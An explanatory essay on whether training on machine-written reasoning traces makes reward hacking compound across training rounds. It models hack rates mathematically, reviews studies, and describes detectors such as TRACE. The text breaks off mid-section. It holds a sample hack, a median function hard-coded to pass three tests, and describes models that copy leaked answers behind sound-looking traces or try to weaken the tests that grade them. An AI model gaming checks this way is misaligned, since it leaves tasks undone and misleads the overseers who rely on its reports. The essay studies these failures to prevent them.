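# Does training on model-generated reasoning speed up reward hacking?

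## How models learn to reason from human and machine text

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Models learn to write traces from examples. In 2021, developers paid people to write these examples. As of 2026, models write most of the reasoning examples in the training recipes that developers publish, either for their own further training or for other models to imitate. One worry about this change is that bad habits build up, especially reward hacking, in which a model earns a high training score without doing the intended task.

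### One problem through three stages of training

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school maths problems with written solutions. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the task is to find how many each person eats. The solution has three lines: four batches of two dozen make 8 dozen cookies, 8 dozen is 96, and 96 divided by 16 is 6.

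A model first trains on this kind of material during pretraining. It starts with random parameters and processes trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more likely. A recipe page that equates a dozen with twelve helps a little with Beth's problem, as does a forum post about splitting a bill. Until recently, people wrote nearly all of this text.

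Supervised fine-tuning applies the same objective to a much narrower set of texts. The model sees a problem $x$ and an example solution $y$, and training minimises $-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$, which makes each token of the solution more likely given the problem and the tokens before it. The objective gives a crucial "96" the same weight as a filler word. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a six-billion-parameter model on full solutions, including the written steps, it solved 20.6% of test problems, compared with 5.2% when they fine-tuned it to output only the final number.

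Reinforcement learning needs only the final answer, 6, not a worked solution. The model writes several attempts, a program compares each final number with 6, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a widely used version called GRPO. Each attempt gets an advantage, $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean}(r))/\text{std}(r)$, where $r_i$ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all attempts at the same problem. If 4 of 16 attempts at Beth's problem end in 6 and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Every token in a successful attempt gets the same +1.73, whether or not it helped reach the answer.

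Suppose one of the four successes reads, "Beth has 4 batches and 2 dozen, and 4 + 2 = 6." The reasoning is nonsense, but the number is right, so the attempt receives the same +1.73 as a proper derivation. This is a shortcut, a way of reaching a rewarded answer without the reasoning the task was meant to require, and the checker cannot detect it. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes such checkers as fixed rules, typically unit tests for code and reference answers for maths. They avoid the cost and noise of human grading, but they work only where somebody already has the answer or a test for it, and many judge only the end of the trace.

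### From paid authors to filtered samples

Contractors wrote the reasoning in the GSM8K solutions, with instructions to explain their work as fully as possible. Even this dataset was partly machine-made, because contractors could start from questions drafted by GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, and software added the calculator annotations inside the solutions.

Two years later, people had moved from writing solutions to marking them. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) released PRM800K, a dataset of 800,000 human judgements of individual reasoning steps as positive, negative or neutral. A model fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote all 75,000 solutions.

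By then other researchers had shown how to do without both the authors and the markers. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, gave a pretrained model a small set of worked examples (ten, for instance) and a large set of problems with answers but no solutions. Their loop runs as follows:

1. The model writes a trace and an answer for every problem.
2. The researchers keep the traces whose answers are correct, a step known as outcome filtering.
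3. For each problem the model got wrong, they put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint and ask for a trace that leads to it.
4. They fine-tune the original pretrained model on everything they kept, and start again with the improved model as the writer.

On GSM8K, the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J scored 10.7% this way, compared with 5.8% when fine-tuned to answer directly and 3.1% when given only worked examples in its prompt. These scores are very low by present standards, but the method has lasted. It uses a correct answer as a proxy for correct reasoning, so nobody has to check the reasoning itself.

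In *Beyond Human Data* (2023), Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues at Google DeepMind scaled up the loop and called it ReST-EM. They sampled many varied solutions per problem, whereas STaR had used only the model's most likely one. They kept the solutions that passed a right-or-wrong check, fine-tuned on them, and repeated. They left out the hint step because in early trials it produced many more solutions with a correct answer but incorrect reasoning. The resulting models beat models fine-tuned on human-written solutions. Gains shrank after a couple of rounds, which Singh and colleagues say may have been due to overfitting on small problem sets (7,500 problems in maths and 2,342 in coding).

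Each round of STaR and ReST-EM fine-tunes the original pretrained model instead of continuing from the previous round's parameters. Faults can therefore accumulate across rounds only through the training text, in traces that survived the filter. Ordinary reinforcement learning updates the same parameters at every step, so faults can carry over in the parameters themselves.

*DeepSeek-R1* combined these ideas in January 2025. DeepSeek first trained a model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, without first fine-tuning it on solutions written by humans or models. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and whether the output followed the required format. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high school math students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek left out human solutions because it thought human patterns of reasoning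 might limit what the model could discover.

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained a second model, R1, starting from cleaned-up versions of them. It sampled traces from R1-Zero and kept those with correct answers and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results, which gave a starting set of a few thousand examples. After a round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek sampled from the new model, again kept only correct answers, and collected about 600,000 reasoning traces for further fine-tuning. People edited and checked some of this reasoning but wrote very little of it from scratch.

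DeepSeek also trained several smaller models on the larger model's reasoning traces, and this became a standard shortcut for other developers. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) lists Sky-T1, s1K, Bespoke-Stratos and OpenThoughts among the public sets of machine-written traces that can teach a smaller model to reason well through fine-tuning alone.

### What developers disclose about the mix

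Machine-written text has since moved into pretraining, which used to rely on human text. Two reports from the Institute of Foundation Models at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence document this change most clearly. *K2-V2* (December 2025) calls the team's approach to pretraining "conservative". The team prioritized natural text in a run of about 12 trillion tokens and held most synthetic data back for later stages, though the corpus already included some 950 billion words of machine-written questions and answers. The successor report, *K2-Horizon* (November 2026), describes a main corpus of 22 trillion tokens, and about 10 trillion of the tokens in training are synthetic. Nearly 17% of the corpus, or roughly 3.7 trillion tokens, consists of problem-solving traces with explicit reasoning.

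The maths portion starts from about 250 million problems, nearly thirty thousand times as many as GSM8K has. Two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, wrote the solutions. The team did not check them against reference answers, arguing that a long trace with a wrong answer still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps, and that an error such as 2 + 2 = 5 is ordinary label noise. The team did remove truncated texts and endless loops. It also had to remove a phrase wishing the solver good luck from the end of 73% of the programming tasks that GPT-OSS wrote, which was easy to spot because its wording and position were always the same.

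Other disclosures also show heavy use of synthetic text, but they measure different things. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the American developer Arcee, to help fill training mixes of 10 and 20 trillion tokens. About 6.5 trillion of the synthetic tokens were rephrased web text. A model chose the words, but the content came largely from existing pages, so the token count is a poor guide to how much machine reasoning the Arcee model learned from. *It's All Training* (2026) describes an entirely synthetic pretraining corpus for small models, generated from 50,000 Wikipedia articles.

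These figures show that a competitive model can take nearly half of its pretraining text from other models, but they do not give an industry average or show what the largest commercial developers do. *K2-Horizon* describes data pipelines as the part of model development that open releases most rarely disclose, and closed developers have even less reason to publish theirs.

### Three meanings of "model-generated reasoning"

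The phrase "training on model-generated reasoning" covers three arrangements, and what happens to a bad trace differs in each. One example of a bad trace is the attempt that solved Beth's problem by adding 4 and 2.

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from attempts it has just written. If an attempt passes the check, one update makes similar text more likely, and the attempt is not used again. Failed attempts make similar text less likely. If adding the numbers in the question usually gives the wrong answer, the many failures will tend to outweigh the occasional lucky success.

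Self-training methods such as STaR and ReST-EM collect a model's attempts that pass a filter, then fine-tune a model to reproduce them token by token. If an attempt passed by using a trick, fine-tuning teaches the trick too. The filter discards failed attempts that used the same trick, so training does not discourage it. A developer can also reuse the dataset to train later models.

Distillation trains a student model to imitate reasoning traces from a different model, the teacher. The student may never have produced such traces unaided. Filtering is optional, and the unverified maths data of *K2-Horizon* would include a trace even if it added 4 and 2 and got 7. The choice of teacher can matter more than the number of examples. In *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025), the developer Motif Technologies added synthetic traces from two different teachers to its fine-tuning data and compared the results.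 Traces from seed-oss-36b raised the student's score on a coding benchmark from 51.78 to 63.69, while traces from GPT-OSS-120B lowered it to 33.92. Motif hypothesises that the second teacher's style of reasoning was too unlike the student's own. GPT-OSS-120B is also one of the main sources of the K2-Horizon corpus, apparently without the same damage, so the effect probably also depends on the student and the stage of training.

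A single model can go through all three arrangements. R1 learned from R1-Zero's edited traces, then from scores on its own attempts, then from a filtered set of its own samples, and its output was later used to train smaller models. Evidence about one arrangement therefore does not necessarily apply to the others.

### Reward hacking, and what a trace can reveal

The score used in training is the proxy reward. The true reward is the score that would measure what the designers want, and they usually cannot compute it. Reward hacking is earning the proxy reward without doing the intended task. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and the reward is 1 if the function passes three tests. A model could submit this:

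```
def median(xs):
    if xs == [3, 1, 2]: return 2
    if xs == [5, 9]: return 7
    if xs == [4]: return 4
```

All three tests pass, so the proxy reward is 1. The function returns nothing for any other list, so the true reward is 0. Adding 4 and 2 in Beth's problem is a milder shortcut, because the person who asked still got the right number. A shortcut counts as reward hacking when it leaves the task undone, as the median function does.

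DeepSeek kept learned reward models (neural networks that score answers) out of R1-Zero's training because it had seen models exploit them during long runs. Fixed rules are harder to fool, but models can evidently still fool them when the rules consist of three weak tests.

A model's hacking rate is the share of its attempts that are reward hacks. Reward-hacking drift is an unintended rise in that rate, either over rounds (cycles of sampling, filtering and training) or over model generations (the successive models a developer releases). Hacking at a constant rate, such as 2% in every round, is a fault but does not count as drift.

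Whether anyone catches the hacking depends partly on the traces, and three properties of a trace are easy to confuse. Legibility is whether a person can read and follow it. Faithfulness is whether it reflects what actually produced the answer. STaR's hint step shows how a trace can have the first without the second. Imagine that the model has failed Beth's problem, and the researchers put the answer, 6, into the prompt. The model then writes:

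> Beth bakes 8 dozen cookies, which is 96. Sharing 96 among 16 people gives 6 each.

The arithmetic is easy to follow, but if the model would have ended on 7 had the hint been 7, then the answer came from the hint rather than the arithmetic. STaR removes the hint before fine-tuning, so the model learns from the trace as though it had found the answer unaided. On GSM8K, such traces made up very little of the training data, so the example illustrates the distinction better than it explains STaR's results.

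Monitorability is how well someone reading the trace can tell what the model is doing, including any misbehaviour. A trace can be monitorable without being completely faithful. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that models exploiting flaws in their rewards often write phrases such as "Let's hack", and a monitor that catches those phrases is useful even if the trace omits much else. They give two reasons why a trace might expose misbehaviour. On hard problems, a model has to use the trace as working memory, so some of its real reasoning must appear there. On easier problems, it may just tend to think aloud, and training could remove that tendency. The median function is one of the easier problems, because hard-coding three return values takes so little reasoning that the model doesn't need to write the plan down.

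## The argument that hidden shortcuts compound

Suppose a developer samples 1,000 solutions to a set of coding problems, and ten of them hard-code the test answers the way the median function did. All ten pass the tests, as do about half of the 990 honest attempts. The developer trains only on the solutions that pass, so hacks make up 2% of the training set, up from 1% of the samples. If the model learns to produce hacks at the rate they appear in its training set, its next 1,000 solutions will contain about twenty, and filtering will increase their share again.

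The worry that hidden shortcuts compound depends on a loop like this one. Bad tests clearly contribute to the loop, but the claim has to establish that the source of the text also matters, which is less obvious.

### The claim

The claim is that the hacking rate rises faster in a training run where models wrote a larger share of the reasoning examples. The comparison is between runs that start from the same model and use the same tasks, checks and amount of training.

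The conditions exclude evidence that seems relevant but is weak. If a new model hacks more than its predecessor, its developer may have given it harder tasks, looser tests or more reinforcement learning, and any of these could raise the hacking rate even if people had written every fine-tuning example. "Faster" also means that the hacking rate should keep rising from round to round, and rise more steeply when the share of human-written examples is smaller. A batch of synthetic traces that contains some hacks might instead raise the rate once and leave it there, which would not match this prediction.

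The argument would be false if runs with 10% and 90% human-written reasoning drifted at the same pace, or if the run with more human text drifted faster. Testing it properly requires human solutions to the problems the model attempts and a task with a computable true reward, since otherwise nobody can count the hacks. In pure reinforcement learning the model writes all the text it learns from, so the human share can vary only in training before or between the reinforcement learning stages.

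### Six premises

The argument for the claim has six premises:

1. Checks on final answers let some bad reasoning through.
2. Training on a trace copies the habits behind it as well as the answer.
3. Later reinforcement learning makes those habits more common.
4. The effect accumulates over rounds, and from one model to the next.
5. Human-written reasoning on the same tasks would do less harm.
6. The shortcuts become harder to see in the traces.

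Bad reasoning that passes the checks, gets copied in training and then grows would be enough to cause drift. But unless human-written reasoning does less harm, this is a problem with weak checks rather than with model-generated reasoning in particular. The loss of visibility matters because developers can usually do something about a shortcut if they can see it spreading.

Different authors defend different parts of this argument. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) gives examples from maths and code where the reasoning trace looks plausible but the model is exploiting a loophole, such as a hint in its prompt. These traces would pass an answer check, and a person skimming them might miss the problem too.

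*Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, argues that training a model's successors on its successful traces teaches them to be the kind of entity that wrote those traces. One objection, which the essay acknowledges, is that the traces are selected because they succeed, regardless of the values they express. Forethought replies that students have picked up a teacher's tendencies even after researchers removed every example of the teacher acting on them. It also concedes that developers can probably undo easily noticed, well-defined behaviours by training against them. That concession covers hard-coded test answers, but not the more worrying case of a general habit of working out what the grader will reward.

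In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues reach a similar view from an experiment in which they trained a model only on honest solutions, yet it hacked more afterward. They had generated the solutions with a prompt that encouraged hacking, then removed the prompt for training. They say this mechanism almost certainly does not explain why today's frontier models hack.

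In *Reward Hacking Behavior Can Generalize Across Tasks*, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI chat model, went through repeated rounds of sampling, selecting the highest-scoring outputs and fine-tuning on them. It then hacked 2.6 times as often on four datasets outside its training. Pin-Yu Chen, a researcher quoted in IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*, imagines a model that starts to cheat and passes its "bad genes" to later generations. Chen's team found that fine-tuning a student on a cheating teacher raised the student's rate of cheating, but this tested only one generation, and the argument is about many. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) also raise the possibility of amplification across generations in *Countdown-Code*.

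The case for human text comes mainly from Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2*. Byrnes argues that pretraining on what people write disposes a model to write the same things. People who behave nicely in internet text seldom turn out to be plotting, so a model that imitates them mostly stays nice too. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks then selects for success by any available means. Byrnes describes a trade-off in which developers gain competence but lose some of the good behaviour that came from human text. Fixing buggy training environments would let them lose less of it for the same gain, but Byrnes does not know whether the loss can fall to zero.

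This argument is about a model's general character and is only loosely related to who should write maths solutions. Byrnes mainly worries about a future kind of AI that does not learn by imitation. In *LLMs Are Still Mostly Powered by Imitative Learning, Not RL*, Byrnes describes reinforcement learning on checkable tasks as a small change to today's models, though it makes them much better at things companies care about. The worry therefore applies less to current models, but it applies more as models imitate text from other models trained with reinforcement learning, such as the trillions of tokens of traces in K2-Horizon.

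Cohen and Hutter's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* defends a far stronger thesis, that advanced imitation learners would likely not cause human extinction. That thesis could be true even if the people they imitate take shortcuts when solving maths problems.

An OpenAI paper on *CoT Monitoring* explains why we should expect traces to be readable. Models pretrain on human text, so the traces that most help them reach a correct answer will probably be in human language, and reinforcement learning will then strengthen those traces. The premise about hidden shortcuts reverses this reasoning: with less human text in the training mix, there is less reason to expect readable traces.

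### The arithmetic of one round

A small model makes the loop precise. Let $h$ be the share of attempts that are hacks, counting the ones a check catches, and suppose hacks pass the check $r$ times as often as honest attempts. After filtering, hacks and honest attempts remain in the proportion $rh$ to $1-h$. If the model copies the filtered set perfectly, the next round's hacking rate is

$$h' = \frac{rh}{1+(r-1)h}.$$

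Each round multiplies the odds of a hack, $h/(1-h)$, by $r$. With $r = 2$ and a starting rate of 1%, the odds go from 1 in 99 to 2 in 99, then 4 in 99. The hacking rate is 7.5% after three rounds and 39% after six, and it passes 50% in the seventh.

The slow start matters in practice because Singh and colleagues saw most of their gains from self-training in the first couple of rounds, and two rounds at $r = 2$ raise the share of hacks only from 1% to about 4%. For hacks to become a majority, the loop has to continue through later training or later models. Cleaning up the initial data delays this less than one might hope. If only one attempt in 10,000 is a hack at the start, hacks still pass half of all attempts in the fourteenth round at $r = 2$. Reducing the advantage of hacks delays it far more. At $r = 1.1$ and a 1% start, hacks don't pass half until round 49.

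At $r = 1$ the rate does not change. The argument therefore differs from model collapse, in which a model's output degrades as it trains on its predecessors' text, even if nothing favours the bad samples.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse a more general version. In their loop a selector sees $K$ samples and tends to keep the one with the higher score $s(x)$. As $K$ grows, the probability of an output $x$ in the next round approaches

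$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{s(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{s}]}.$$

This is the equation above when there are only two kinds of output and $e^{s}$ is $r$ times as large for hacks. They prove that such a loop converges on the highest-scoring outputs that the starting model could already produce. They also show that choosing among $K$ samples can multiply an output's probability by at most $K$ in one round, so if a developer keeps one attempt in four, the probability of a hack can grow at most fourfold per round.

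In their experiments, they retrained an image generator on its own pictures, favouring those that a classifier labelled as aeroplanes. Over ten rounds, the generator collapsed towards producing only aeroplanes, without any new aeroplane pictures from outside.

### Human text and better checks

Now let a share $m$ of each round's training data be human-written text with no hacks in it. Hacks can come only from the remaining $1-m$, so

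$$h' = (1-m)\,\frac{rh}{1+(r-1)h}.$$

For $r$ above 1, setting $h' = h$ gives the level at which the rate settles:

$$h^* = \frac{(1-m)r-1}{r-1},$$

or zero if that is negative. With $r = 2$, a human share of 20% leaves hacking at 60% in the long run. A share of 50% drives it to zero, though extremely slowly: starting from 1%, it takes 100 rounds to halve.

The other remedy is to improve the check. If the improved check catches a fraction $c$ of the hacks that used to pass, then $r = 2(1-c)$. Once $c$ exceeds 50%, hacks pass less often than honest attempts, and hacking dies out even without human data. All the runs below start at 1%.

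| Round | No human text, $r=2$ | 20% human text, $r=2$ | 50% human text, $r=2$ | No human text, check catches 60% of hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.99% | 0.80% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 3.9% | 0.97% | 0.51% |
| 5 | 24% | 9.1% | 0.95% | 0.33% |
| 7 | 56% | 19% | 0.93% | 0.21% |
| 10 | 91% | 39% | 0.91% | 0.11% |
| Long run | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |

While hacks are rare, each round multiplies the hacking rate by roughly $2(1-c)(1-m)$, where $c$ is the fraction of hacks caught and $m$ is the fraction of the data that is human. Catching a fifth of the hacks therefore slows early growth as much as making a fifth of the data human. Hacking dies out when the product is below 1, and combining the two remedies can bring it below that threshold. If a check catches a quarter of hacks, just over a third of the data needs to be human, and if it catches 40%, about a sixth does.

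So better checks can replace human data, and at scale they would probably be cheaper. People would have to write 50 million solutions to cover 20% of the 250 million maths problems behind K2-Horizon. A check is expensive to build, but it can then be used on every attempt.

The arithmetic also limits the original claim to cases where $r$ is above 1 and hacks are still rare. In those cases, the run with less human text drifts faster, or is the only one to drift. If $r$ is at or below 1, neither run drifts, and the source of the text affects only how quickly hacking fades.

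*FrogNano* (2026) reports the training of a small coding agent under something close to full blocking. Over five training iterations, the agent's benchmark score rose from 49.1% to 61.5%. It attempted hacks at a rate of about 2–3% throughout, mostly by trying to weaken the tests that graded it, and the surrounding software blocked every attempt. The model predicts this lack of growth, but it also predicts that attempts should disappear after one round if none of them ever passes, and they did not. Real training adjusts existing habits instead of replacing them with the contents of the filtered data, so a habit that is never rewarded can probably linger for a long time.

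### Whether hacks keep their advantage

A constant $r$ is the most consequential assumption, because the whole result turns on whether $r$ is above or below 1. Research on noisy rewards has found the same boundary. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed GRPO with a checker that makes mistakes. If $p$ is the share of attempts that are wrong, its rate of change is

$$\dot p = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

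where $\eta$ is the step size, $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the reward, and $J$ is the pass rate of correct solutions minus the pass rate of wrong ones. Wrong answers take over only if $J$ is negative, which means that they pass more often than right ones.

Rad and colleagues tested this by training a three-billion-parameter model on Python problems and flipping the test results at random. The model solved about 12.8% of problems before training and 20.8% after training with accurate test results. It still improved, to 14.6%, when all correct solutions and 70% of wrong ones passed. When only 50% of correct solutions and 60% of wrong ones passed, it fell to 0.16%.

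These results are reassuring about checks that make random errors, but less so about hacks. Random errors are equally likely to let any wrong answer through, whereas a hack passes because of what it contains. A test suite could reject nearly all ordinary mistakes, and so have a high $J$, but still accept one particular trick every time.

A second difference favours the optimists. Rad and colleagues compare wrong solutions with correct ones, while $r$ compares hacks with honest *attempts*, many of which fail. In the example of the developer with 1,000 samples, hacks always pass and half of the honest attempts do. If training on the honest attempts that passed the filter taught the model to get every honest attempt right, $r$ would drop from 2 to 1 after one round, and hacking would stop rising at 2%. Hacking continues to compound only if honest attempts keep failing. That could happen if the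 developer moves to harder problems each round, or if the model's real ability stops improving while the tests stay loose.

The advantage of hacks can also grow during training. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) studied a reward based on how well a model's answers agree with each other, without reference answers. At first, agreement tracked correctness and the model improved quickly. Later, the same reward could favour confident but wrong answers. In the simple model, $r$ can start below 1 and end above it even if the reward rule stays the same, so a measurement from early in training may not hold later.

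### Whether copies are faithful

The equations assume that a model trained on a set with 2% hacks will hack 2% of the time. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, give reasons to doubt this. They prove a general version of the selection step, showing that picking the highest-scoring of several samples increases misbehaviour if higher-scoring samples tend to misbehave more, and decreases it if they tend to misbehave less. They also retrained 108 models, which they had first trained to misbehave in various ways, using seven methods that push a model to agree with itself. Most of these methods use the model's own outputs as training text.

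Sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) generally increased, but reward hacking generally fell, and two of the methods reduced it in 80% of runs. Much of the reduction appeared even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on its own outputs without selecting among them. The simple model predicts no change in that case, so the fine-tuning must have failed to reproduce some of the hacking.

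Losing 20% of the hacks with each copy has the same effect on the equation as a 20% share of clean human text. At $r = 2$, losing half of them would stop the growth. However, the result is weaker evidence against compounding than it may seem, because these experiments had no loose test that rewarded the hacks. Africa and Mani also used fine-tuning to introduce the hacking, and they regard it as a brittle behaviour that changes easily with the prompt or the sampling method. Hacking that a model learned because it was rewarded may be more durable.

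The copying rate also seems to vary between models. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that, after fine-tuning on examples of hacking, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models hacked new coding problems much more readily than Alibaba's Qwen 3 models did.

### Whether human data is clean and covers the tasks

People also write code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Suppose 1% of the human solutions are hacks, and human text makes up half of the data. With $r = 2$, hacking now settles at about 7% instead of dying out, because each round adds a few new hacks for the filter to multiply. Ferbach and colleagues prove a similar result for mixtures of real and selected data. The real data can keep the model from moving far, but selection still raises the average score above its starting level. In one of their image experiments, with two-thirds real data, the mix of image types stayed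 roughly even while the score rose and then levelled off. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) examines how much protection real data gives in the harder case where somebody selects the synthetic samples maliciously.

Reinforcement learning has a rough substitute for this anchor, a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. Rad and colleagues show that with such a penalty, the share of wrong answers settles at an intermediate level even when the check favours them. That level is higher than the reference model's, so even with the penalty, the trained model keeps whatever faults the reference model had and gains some.

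The bigger problem may be that the formula assumes human text is spread evenly over everything the model attempts. If a developer pays for solutions to only the easier half of the tasks, human text could make up half of the data overall but none of it on the harder half. Unless honest behavior carries over from easy tasks to hard ones, hacking on the harder half follows the table's first column. Honest attempts also fail most often on the harder tasks, so $r$ is likely to be highest where human solutions are missing.

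## Whether checking answers keeps bad reasoning out

An answer check removes most bad reasoning, but it misses any that happens to reach the right answer. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a maths problem. Forty are sound and reach the right answer. The other 60 contain an invalid step, but 6 of them reach the right answer anyway. The check keeps 46 attempts, of which 6 (13%) are unsound, down from 60% before the check.

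More generally, let $s$ be the share of attempts that are sound, and let sound and unsound attempts pass at rates $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Unsound traces then make up

$$\frac{(1-s)\beta}{s\alpha+(1-s)\beta}$$

of what the filter keeps. Harder problems make this worse. If only 10 attempts in 100 are sound and a tenth of the other 90 pass, 9 of the 19 surviving traces are unsound, or 47%. Sampling more attempts does not help, because it adds sound and unsound traces in the same proportions. The format of the answer matters too. A blind guess at a four-option multiple-choice question passes a quarter of the time, which would raise the 13% in the first example to 27%. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guesses almost never pass.

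### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) tested this on GSM8K in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model in two ways. One version imitated the human-written solutions. The other went through the STaR loop, with the final answer as its only check and five human solutions in its prompt. The two versions got similar shares of problems wrong, 22.3% and 23.5% respectively. People then checked every step of a sample of solutions with right answers, and found a mistake in 11.4% of those from the imitation version and 19.8% of those from the STaR version.

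One of these mistakes was in a problem about a man who changes his face mask twice each time he goes out, and goes out three times a day. The question is how many masks he uses every two days. The model correctly worked out that he uses 6 a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by 2 and got the right answer, 12.

The measurements are noisy. The rates of faulty traces are 4.8% and 7.9% if a mistake counts only when both human raters found it, and 18.0% and 31.7% if one rater is enough. Uesato and colleagues also applied answer-only training to the version that had already imitated people, and its rate of faulty traces rose only from 11.4% to 12.1%. So the larger gap may have more to do with the missing human examples than with any harm from checking answers.

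Newer models still reach right answers through unsound reasoning. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, used a language model, Qwen3-32B, to judge reasoning traces from three other models on competition maths. It found an invalid step in 20–40% of the traces with right answers. When they then trained a seven-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, its accuracy rose steadily, but the unsound share of its right answers stayed at around 30%. This means the unsound share of all its attempts grew. For example, if accuracy rises from 20% to 60% and 30% of right answers remain unsound, unsound right answers go from 6% to 18% of all attempts.

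But much of what these studies count as unsound is fairly innocent. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted the faults in the reasoning behind correct answers from a small model trained with rewards only for final answers. The largest group, with 34 cases, used an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by $x$ without ruling out zero. A strict examiner would take off a mark for this, but it is not cheating. Another 22 were numerical coincidences, like cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4.

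A further 21 were what Mang and colleagues call miracle steps, where a confused derivation suddenly produces the right result. These matter most for the worry about hidden shortcuts, because the answer seems to have come from somewhere other than the reasoning. When the researchers made the model answer without any reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely outputs for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other faults. They favour the explanation that the model had memorised some answers during pretraining. The gap fits that explanation, though allowing 64 candidates makes the test lenient.

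Larger models also reached correct answers by unsound reasoning. Mang and colleagues collected 32 problems that the small model had solved only by unsound reasoning, and gave them to leading models of 2025. GPT-5 got 29 right, 4 of them by unsound reasoning, and o4-mini got 25 right, 12 of them by unsound reasoning. These rates of unsound reasoning are unusually high because of how the problems were selected, and newer models have since replaced all the ones tested.

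In programming, a loose check can also accept wrong answers. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compares reinforcement learning on a loose set of tests with training on a stricter set. Under the loose tests, 8.82% of rewarded attempts were programs that the stricter tests rejected. An audit of 2,821 such programs confirmed that about 48% were wrong, with a 95% interval of 36% to 61%. The rest included acceptable programs that failed because of faulty strict tests or time limits. If the audited programs are typical, about 4% of the rewards went to wrong code. According to the paper, the loose tests rewarded wrong programs the model was already writing but did not teach it to write more of them. Khalifa and colleagues also found that some hacks survived filtering in *Countdown-Code*.

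### Shortcuts that leave the trace looking sound

Anyone who reads the face-mask solution can spot the mistake, but STaR's hinted traces are harder to catch because every step can be valid. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* describes a way to detect this kind of shortcut. The researchers trained models on maths problems whose ID numbers matched the correct answers. The models learned to copy the ID while writing what looked like ordinary derivations. To identify the copied answers, the researchers swapped in a wrong ID and noted where the model then failed.

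Their detection method, TRACE, relies on copying being quicker than solving:

1. Cut a finished trace at several points, such as a quarter and half of the way through.
2. At each cut, insert the marker that ends the reasoning, so that the model has to answer at once. In maths, the researchers sampled five answers per cut.
3. Score those answers with the reward used in training, and take the average.
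4. Plot the average reward against the share of the trace that the model had, and measure the area under the curve.

If Beth's cookie problem had the ID 6, a model that works out the answer might earn average rewards of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its trace, for an area under the curve of about 0.33. A model that copies the ID might earn 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1 and 1, for an area of 0.95. TRACE flags a trace if its area exceeds the average for the same model before reinforcement learning.

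The researchers report detection as an F1 score, which combines the share of flagged traces that are hacks with the share of hacks that the detector flags. A perfect detector scores 1. For a three-billion-parameter model that had learned to use leaked answers, TRACE scored close to 1 in maths, while a 72-billion-parameter model that read the full traces levelled off around 0.7. On programming tasks, TRACE scored about 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter model that read the traces scored below 0.1. TRACE could also help find the loophole. When the researchers sorted answers into high-scoring and low-scoring groups and asked a language model to compare them, the model picked out the ID numbers.

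TRACE can raise false alarms, because a model that knows the answer to an easy problem early may keep writing, which also produces a large area. If the model already hacked before reinforcement learning, the threshold will be too high and TRACE may miss hacking. The researchers also expect that penalising large areas during training would teach models to hack in ways that earn reward only at the end of the trace.

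TRACE also needs access to the reward and many sampled answers. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, avoid both by measuring how firmly the model has settled on an answer, whether or not the answer is right. After each step, they force the model to answer and take the probabilities $p_i$ that it assigns to the possible next tokens. They then compute the negative entropy,

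$$C=\sum_i p_i\log p_i.$$

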